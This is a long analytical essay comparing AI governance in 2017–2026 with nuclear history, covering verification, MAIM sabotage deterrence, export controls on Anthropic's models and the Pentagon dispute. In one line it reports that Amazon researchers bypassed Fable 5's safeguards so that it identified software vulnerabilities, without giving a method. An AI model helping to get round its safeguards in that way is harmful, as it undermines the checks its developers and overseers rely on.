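The UN's AI panel resembles its climate panel more than the IAEA. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes that comparison and warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political support. The IAEA was weak at first too. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after governments founded it, and did not begin inspecting whole national programmes until the 1970s. But its founding statute provided for inspectors, and no AI body outside Europe has a comparable provision.

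Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). His forecast is untested. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an AI agency that took as long to found as the IAEA would appear in 2034.

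### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have moved faster than the UN, but not very far. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two sides also used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement about "AI incidents" and an American one about "SI incidents", since the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence".

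That article's headline compares the channel with the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and eighteen years after Hiroshima. The AI channel came much sooner. A hotline is the least demanding form of arms control, because it limits no one's weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

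Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, a milder version of the American position of 1946.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a more substantial agreement. He first said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that later in the same interview he said no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second commitment is much narrower, because a drone's choice of target is a military decision but hardly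 a major operation. It would permit the weapons that diplomats were arguing about in Geneva that same week.

Both versions rely on the safeguard that Maas called largely inadequate in 2019. An officer who approves fifty computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in every decision but may not have properly examined any of the targets. Bessent also did not describe any way for either side to check the other.

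### How inspectors could check

Nuclear verification begins with a state declaring its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find and ask for an explanation if the two differ by roughly a significant quantity. Verifying an AI agreement would require answers to more questions, including where the chips are, what they are computing, what the finished model can do and what software a weapon is running.

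In 2017 Allen and Chan expected inspectors to run into difficulty almost immediately, because AI development would leave few physical markers. They were wrong about the most powerful systems. Epoch AI now tracks the construction of the largest AI data centres using satellite images and building permits. Its analysts examine the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and from that how much electricity its chips can use. Nuclear sites are not always easier to find. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and the public learned of it only in 2009.

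A rough calculation shows why the big projects are conspicuous. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. The number of chips needed is

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

About 29,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each use about 40 megawatts, which is hard to conceal, and the largest sites use many times that. But if training efficiency triples every year, the same capability needs only about 1,070 chips and 1.5 megawatts three years later, and those chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

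A satellite also cannot show what the chips are doing, since a site training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Allen and Chan's claim is therefore partly right. It holds for small systems and for whatever happens indoors, but it failed for the largest projects, largely because Allen and Chan underestimated how much those would cost.

Mauricio Baker made the main case that inspectors could manage anyway, in a 2023 study of how governments had checked nuclear agreements. He focused on AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and concluded that, given enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those arms controllers had already handled. The Cold War rivals had accepted intrusive inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where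 they could X-ray departing missiles to check that none was a banned type. To prepare for AI inspections, Baker thought, engineers would have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to start with a partial system that they could expand in a crisis.

Yonadav Shavit described one possible method in a paper published the same year. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the record really produced those weights. They would then examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints that matched no declared run. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips took part in a secret run, the chance that a sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is

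P = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

For a country with a million declared chips, the figures from the calculation above give the following results.

| Chips in the secret run | Share of all chips | Chance of detection with 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 2.9% | 95% | about 100 |
| 1,070 | 0.107% | 10% | about 2,800 |

Even 2,800 chips is a manageable number to inspect. The main difficulty is that inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. If SemiAnalysis is right that between 750,000 and a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, a secret training run on 29,000 chips would use less than 4% of them, and those chips might all be undeclared. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with undeclared uranium, but they can look for traces of it in dust and soil. A register of AI chips would have been much easier to start in 2017, before companies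 had sold millions of them, and starting one gets harder every year.

Secrecy is another objection. An inspector who weighs plutonium learns little about how to make a bomb, but one who reruns part of a training process might learn methods that companies no longer publish. Shavit's fingerprints reduce this risk because they reveal nothing about the weights, but someone still has to rerun the training on hardware that both sides trust. Someone could also copy a trained model to a disk and take it elsewhere. Baker's argument is therefore strongest for a ban on very large training runs and weak for a rule about who may possess or use a model.

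Weapons are the hardest case. The 1972 limits on strategic missiles counted launchers because satellites could detect silos but not missiles in storage. Scharre and Lamberth suggested looking for equivalents in AI, such as restrictions on a weapon's visible features or behaviour. An equivalent for autonomy is hard to think of because autonomy has no distinctive physical form. A government might still accept intrusive checks if it was frightened enough, but Baker acknowledged that states gave AI security a fairly low priority.

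### Sabotage as deterrence

Some writers concluded that rivals would threaten one another before they let inspectors in. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

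Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival bid for overwhelming AI superiority sabotages the project. It might begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none makes the bid. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the AI powers are already in this position. It recommends that governments make the position more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

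MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can strike back afterwards with missiles hidden in submarines. MAIM requires a state to act beforehand, on a guess about what its rival will soon be able to do. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq pursued the bomb in secret with more people and money.

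Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. They thought states would see too little of each other's progress, could not be sure that sabotage would stop it, and would risk a war by trying. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that a state might miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm, or attack because of one that had not happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need certainty, because a government may hold back even if it thinks an attack is only likely.

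Hendrycks and Khoja are right that nuclear deterrence never rested on perfect information. But the critics' point about observation is stronger, because MAIM depends on the same visibility that a treaty would. Satellites can show a rival building an enormous data centre, the most visible sign of a bid for dominance, but companies also build those to serve ordinary customers. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run. That may be because the threat works, because nobody has made a bid that would provoke an attack, or because somebody has and the others did not notice.

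## Private companies and government control, 2017 to 2026

Companies own almost all the data centres that a rival might sabotage under MAIM. In 1945 the US government owned the nuclear plants that a rival might have sabotaged, and in 1946 Congress barred anyone else from owning them. Bostrom expected states to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to superintelligence, while Allen and Chan thought government would not dominate AI as it had dominated nuclear technology.

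### Who builds the models and who pays

Companies now produce more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Quartz's summary of the survey lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025. The count depends on what developers announce, so it would miss a model an intelligence agency trained in secret. But a secret rival to the best models would need a very large data centre, which is hard to hide.

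Companies held about 40% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. El Capitan, the largest government machine on the list, had less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory owns El Capitan and uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

The gap in spending was already wide in 2015, and has since grown about tenfold.

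| | 2015 to 2016 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government's unclassified AI research | $1.1 billion (2015) | about $3.3 billion (2025 budget request, non-military) |
| Largest technology companies | $20 billion to $30 billion on AI (2016) | about $650 billion of capital spending (plans for 2026) |
| Company spending as a multiple of government spending | about 20 | about 200 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The $650 billion is what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at the start of 2026, mostly on chips and data centres, and some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing. The government figure excludes the Pentagon, which requested about $13 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, much of it for drones. Including all $13 billion would cut the ratio of company to government spending to about 40. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence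 had called for $32 billion in non-military research funding by 2026, roughly ten times the 2025 request.

The federal government spent about $7.0 trillion in 2025. If it had given AI the share that nuclear weapons took between 1940 and 1996, the bill would have been

0.11 × $7.0 trillion ≈ $770 billion.

Four companies planned to spend about five-sixths of that in 2026. So AI spending is on something like the nuclear scale, but the money comes from shareholders and lenders. Hogarth thought total investment might rise to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level if governments recognized what was at stake. It has probably risen more than 20-fold since 2016, and governments contributed very little of the increase.

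Allen and Chan's forecast is therefore borne out. No state laboratory or state-owned firm has built a model that competes with the best.

### The Manhattan Project idea comes back

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted leaks to China, also predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He thought it absurd to expect the US government to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence on its own. He expected officials to ignore the subject until it frightened them and then move very fast, as they had with the coronavirus in early 2020.

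He did not insist on nationalisation. He thought the government might instead treat the laboratories as the Pentagon treats Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. In either case a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under government direction. The forecast will not be tested until the end of 2028, and it will be hard to judge even then, because a defender could call any large defence contract a government project. A fair test would be whether officials direct the main research.

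The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, went further that November. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The plan shared the Manhattan Project's urgency and use of contractors, but even it would have left the companies as owners, without the state monopoly that followed the wartime project.

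The report gave little argument for the recommendation, and Congress didn't create the programme. A few months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* criticised the idea, arguing that China would see such a project coming and try to stop it. But an official body had seriously proposed a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which is enough to confirm Allen and Chan's modest forecast about radical measures.

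On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order requires the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train scientific models and AI agents, and show the system working on at least one problem within 270 days. It doesn't require companies to hand over models, and the department isn't trying to build the most capable general model.

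The order provided no money. In December the department announced about $320 million of related funding. The four large technology companies planned to spend that much every four or five hours in 2026. The department also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its largest planned machine, Solstice, would be built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and use 100,000 Nvidia chips. In the month Solstice was announced, Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's chips.

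The Department of Energy has also offered private companies land for AI data centres. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium, and Savannah River, where it made plutonium for bombs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the Atomic Energy Commission could own plants like those.

### Licensing without a licence law

By the autumn of 2026 the government had considerable power over the best models anyway. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that officials can delay or stop a release although no law requires a licence. He argued at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing regime but the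 steps together amounted to one. The Center is close to the Democratic Party, so one might discount this a little, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

The first step was an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), two months after Anthropic revealed how good Mythos Preview was at finding security flaws. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. Under a separate clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

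A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered model or provide new money, and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Ten days later it became harder to imagine a major developer declining. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given a small number of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the Commerce Department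 could restrict access even within an office in San Francisco. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The letter gave no specific account of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but if it was right, the Commerce Department had withheld from foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company, which was never true of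 American plutonium.

The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if the company fell short or circumstances changed. This arrangement is more or less a licence, because officials can withdraw the models from the market if Anthropic breaks the conditions.

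On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time Washington had asked this of an American company before a launch. The next day OpenAI offered the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

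Officials dispute the word "licensing". CNBC reported in July that the administration was now dictating which organisations got the newest models, a decision the companies used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews' copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That is formally correct, since OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner answers that OpenAI had just watched what happened to Anthropic.

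His case rests on two episodes, which are too few to infer a system from, and both ended within three weeks with the models on sale. Companies may also now resolve the government's concerns before they become public, in which case the small number of public disputes would be evidence of control. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the rules are secret. On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish the framework it had just finished, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release them.

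The testing is becoming more secret too. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause publication of its model reviews. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's key role in the new programme. The government has therefore made its own tests and rules secret while leaving companies free to publish what they know about AI, roughly the opposite of what Congress did in 1946, when it published the rules and classified the science.

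The government's legal authority is also much weaker than it was in 1946. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The June directive did rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company that wants to challenge such a decision is left mainly with constitutional arguments. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied with it. It has asked for a government power to block unsafe models that is transparent, based on statute and applied equally to all developers. Conner also thinks presidents may need a temporary power of this sort.

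### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was in court over a separate dispute by then. Its contracts did not let the government use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. Press reports at the time described a threat to make the company supply the model on Hegseth's terms under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

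According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. They also designated it a supply-chain risk, a label procurement officials normally use to keep a foreign adversary's equipment out of military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems at almost the same time.

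The Justice Department took a much narrower position in court than Trump and Hegseth had in public. It told the judge that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A ban on all dealings with Anthropic would have affected Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power and also work for the military.

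Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | Blocks the first designation for the time being | |
| April | | Refuses to pause the second designation |
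| August | Finds the first designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | |
| September | | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

The judge in San Francisco called the government's record "slim". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the opinion, the majority in Washington found that the department had ample support for thinking that Claude posed a security risk. In April, MeriTalk had quoted the same court comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war.

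Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to hear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of mid-November, the September ruling stood.

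*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority in the case accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. With nuclear weapons, generals never had to worry that the contractor who assembled a warhead might have views on how they used it, and they would not have tolerated a contractor who did. A government worried enough about this might decide to own its models outright.

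The Pentagon didn't need to take over Anthropic, because OpenAI was willing to sell on the terms that Anthropic refused. In 1946 there was no second supplier of atomic bombs. As long as several companies can build good models, competition gives the government much of what ownership would, at a far lower price. The argument for taking over a company would be much stronger if it pulled well ahead of the rest, or if all the companies refused the same use.

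### Hogarth's ladder, step by step

In 2018 Hogarth predicted that governments would soon be much busier at the bottom of his list of nine steps.

| Step | What had happened by December 2026 | Did governments take it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fund research | American non-military AI research money roughly tripled; Britain set aside £2 billion for its AI plan in 2025 | Yes |
| 2. Set helpful rules and standards | The EU passed its AI Act; China made developers register chatbots | Yes |
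| 3. Subsidise venture capital | Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms from 2000 | Yes, mainly in China |
| 4. Invest directly in key companies | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 | Yes, mainly in chips |
| 5. Become a major customer | The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025 | Yes |
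| 6. Block foreign takeovers | China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus in April 2026 | Yes |
| 7. Block foreign investment | Washington made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in the chip start-up Rain AI | Yes |
| 8. Block foreign partnerships | American chip rules stopped many deals with Chinese firms; the Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested | Partly |
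| 9. Nationalise key companies | No government took over a leading AI company | No |

Manus is the best single piece of evidence for Hogarth's view. Chinese engineers founded the company, which makes AI agents, and moved it to Singapore before selling it to Meta for about $2 billion. Hogarth had thought politicians might even want to undo takeovers, and eight years later Beijing undid this one. He was thinking of Google's purchase of DeepMind, which he hoped to see reversed. Britain has been able to block sensitive takeovers, including AI deals, since January 2022, but it never tried to buy DeepMind back.

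His main forecast has proved correct. The government uses the measures near the bottom of the list more than it did in 2018, though it has not taken the last step. He was wrong to predict that Washington would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

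The ladder also omits measures that a state takes against its own champions. Every step is a way to help domestic companies or keep foreigners away from them. None covers a government that takes a champion's best product off the market, chooses its first customers, or tells government suppliers to drop it, and Washington did all of these in 2026. Hogarth thought of champions as assets that others might buy. By 2026 officials also saw them as a danger, and the nuclear record was a better guide to this than the oil industry's. Washington licensed the sale of H200 chips to China for a quarter of the proceeds but barred Canadians from using Fable 5.

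### China's companies

Private companies make the best Chinese AI models, even though China might have seemed the likeliest place for a state monopoly because the state owns its large banks, oil companies and telephone networks. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba is a listed company. State-owned China Telecom and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also train large models, but theirs are not as good.

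Beijing controls its companies more tightly and more openly than Washington does. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say, and fears that Washington's vetting could become the same thing. In 2021 a state fund also bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. Hogarth had earlier reported talk of such stakes. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, a restriction similar to those placed on the Los Alamos physicists.

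Funding is harder to compare, but neither the United States nor China has financed AI the way the superpowers financed the bomb. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Quartz's report on the Stanford figures. Those figures leave out Chinese state funds, but the $184 billion that the funds are thought to have supplied since 2000 is still less than American investors put in during 2025 alone.

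### A monopoly that failed, or one that is late

The forecast of state monopoly failed. Anyone who reasoned from the nuclear policy of 1946 would have expected governments to own the best AI systems by now and to forbid others from owning them. Twelve years after Bostrom's book came out, companies own all of the best systems, and no legislature has come close to banning private ownership. A monopoly would also have given a government little advantage, since the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is only months behind the best closed one.

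A defender of the analogy can argue that AI's equivalent of Hiroshima came only in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, so the comparable deadline is April 2027. Within three months of Mythos Preview, the government had ordered two models off the market and chosen the first customers for a third. Bostrom suggested in 2016 that openness about what AI can do would help governments see when to step in, and Washington did step in soon after Anthropic described what Mythos could do.

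The second argument has some merit, but what happened to Fable 5 looks more like the licensing of private reactors that began in 1954 than the government monopoly established in 1946.

| | Reactors after 1954 | The best AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private companies | Private companies |
| Basis of control | An act of Congress | A voluntary order, with export controls in reserve |
| Standards | Published regulations | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
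| If officials object | Reasons, a hearing and an appeal to the courts | A letter, and very limited court review |
| Usual length of review | Many months or years | Up to 30 days |

The right-hand column is only slight evidence that AI policy eventually followed the nuclear pattern, because governments commonly require approval before dangerous products can be sold. American regulators approve companies' aircraft designs and new drugs before sale, and state commissions have supervised private electricity companies since the early twentieth century. No forecaster from 2014 to 2020 used the history of reactor licensing to predict prior approval for AI, and Hogarth's essay, the most detailed of the forecasts, does not account for it.

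No law bans private possession of the weights of the most capable models, and no order requires that they stay in government custody. Either would be strong evidence for the nuclear analogy. A law that explicitly required licences would strengthen government control without moving towards government ownership, because it would give companies a recognised right to own what they had a licence for.

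Bostrom's forecast about nationalisation remains untested, since it applies only to projects that a state believes are close to superintelligence. It is becoming harder to defend the forecast on those grounds, because the Trump administration now calls the technology "super intelligence" in its statements to Beijing and still buys it from companies.

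## What critics and defenders of the comparison say, 2023 to 2026

The nuclear comparison became more popular while the forecast of a state monopoly was proving wrong. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Critics replied that the comparison was misleading governments, and its defenders had to explain how it was useful.

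### The case for dropping it

Klyman and Piliero listed ten ways AI resembles nuclear weapons and ten ways it differs, and thought the differences mattered more. They stressed that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

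The nuclear line is less firm than this suggests. France has extracted plutonium from spent fuel for decades to make more fuel for its power stations. Röhrlich argues that governments negotiated which uses counted as dangerous, and that they adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If she is right, governments could negotiate a line for AI too, though they would have to redraw it as models improved.

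Klyman and Piliero recommended rules on what states do with AI. One of their precedents was the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other and required notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggested similar notice of AI incidents and large training runs. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 covers AI incidents but not training runs. They also cited the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, so rules on behaviour need checking as much as rules on technology do.

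Horowitz's 2018 theory left open whether AI would spread quickly or stay with a few rich states, but by 2025 he was more certain. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argued that the comparison is conceptually flawed for three reasons. First, AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no input like plutonium that a few governments can keep from everyone else. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

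The critics' practical complaint is that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Chip controls can delay competitors, and a government has to decide how to use the delay. They also think that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical work.

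The record since then supports Horowitz and Kahn on models but only partly on chips. Four years after the first chip rules, China was still far behind in computing power, so chips have been easier to withhold than they suggested. They also argued that states would have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models slightly behind the best were good enough for most purposes. In 2026 open models were only months behind on most measures, but Chinese companies were still smuggling and renting restricted chips on a large scale. The most likely explanation is that a company with a good free model needs more chips because it has more customers to serve.

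The complaint about wasted time is harder to support. Hatz points out that the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on product safety and responsible innovation. A year of talk about an IAEA for AI evidently did not stop European legislators from finishing the Act in 2024.

Horowitz and Kahn do not want light regulation. One of their preferred examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. No American statute gives an agency that much power over AI models in general.

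They also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case whether a country has it would matter as it does with the bomb. Much of the dispute depends on this concession, because Bostrom and the inventors of MAIM were writing about superintelligence, while Horowitz and Kahn were mostly writing about the AI that existed. Each side can therefore be right about its own subject. But a defender of the comparison who makes this argument can't use the policies of 2026 as evidence unless governments adopted them with superintelligence in mind.

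*Today's AI Threat*, published in 2024 by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that AI is less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate and food failures that might follow one. It warns that treating AI as a single sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to stay widely available, and conclude that neither non-proliferation nor making the models themselves safe will be enough. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand the misuse of such models, the most neglected defence. For instance, a resilient society would repair software flaws quickly once AI makes them easy to find.

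Two of the three had made a version of the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. By November 2026 they were calling AI transformative and expecting it to keep improving quickly. They still thought that how fast people and organisations change would set the pace of its effects, which is close to Ding's view.

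Resilience and controls work better together than advocates of either tend to admit. In 2026, open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A delay that short would be useless for keeping a bomb from a rival, but it helps people who must repair software before attackers find the flaws. Making those repairs is one good answer to Horowitz and Kahn's question about how to use the time gained through controls.

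### What Hatz found

Hatz offers the most careful defence of the comparison. She searched two large databases of academic journals, a preprint repository and the web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", then followed up the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy, and made recommendations for AI. She excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, or that only proposed extending existing treaties. That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas.

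| Problem area | Nuclear history used | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | From the discovery of fission to the Baruch Plan | Secrecy can damage a government's own deliberation and rivals' trust |
| International security | Deterrence, arms racing and non-proliferation | Safety work can add to the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner |
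| International institutions | The IAEA, the NPT and arms treaties | A few states could hold the most advanced AI if they accept rules on its use and share the benefits |
| Domestic safety | Regulation and insurance of nuclear power | Developers should have to show in advance that risks are below a set level |

The works on domestic safety are the newest, and they fit the events of 2026 best because they concern private companies that need official approval. They deserve little credit as forecasts, since most are recommendations written when the EU and several governments were already moving towards safety rules.

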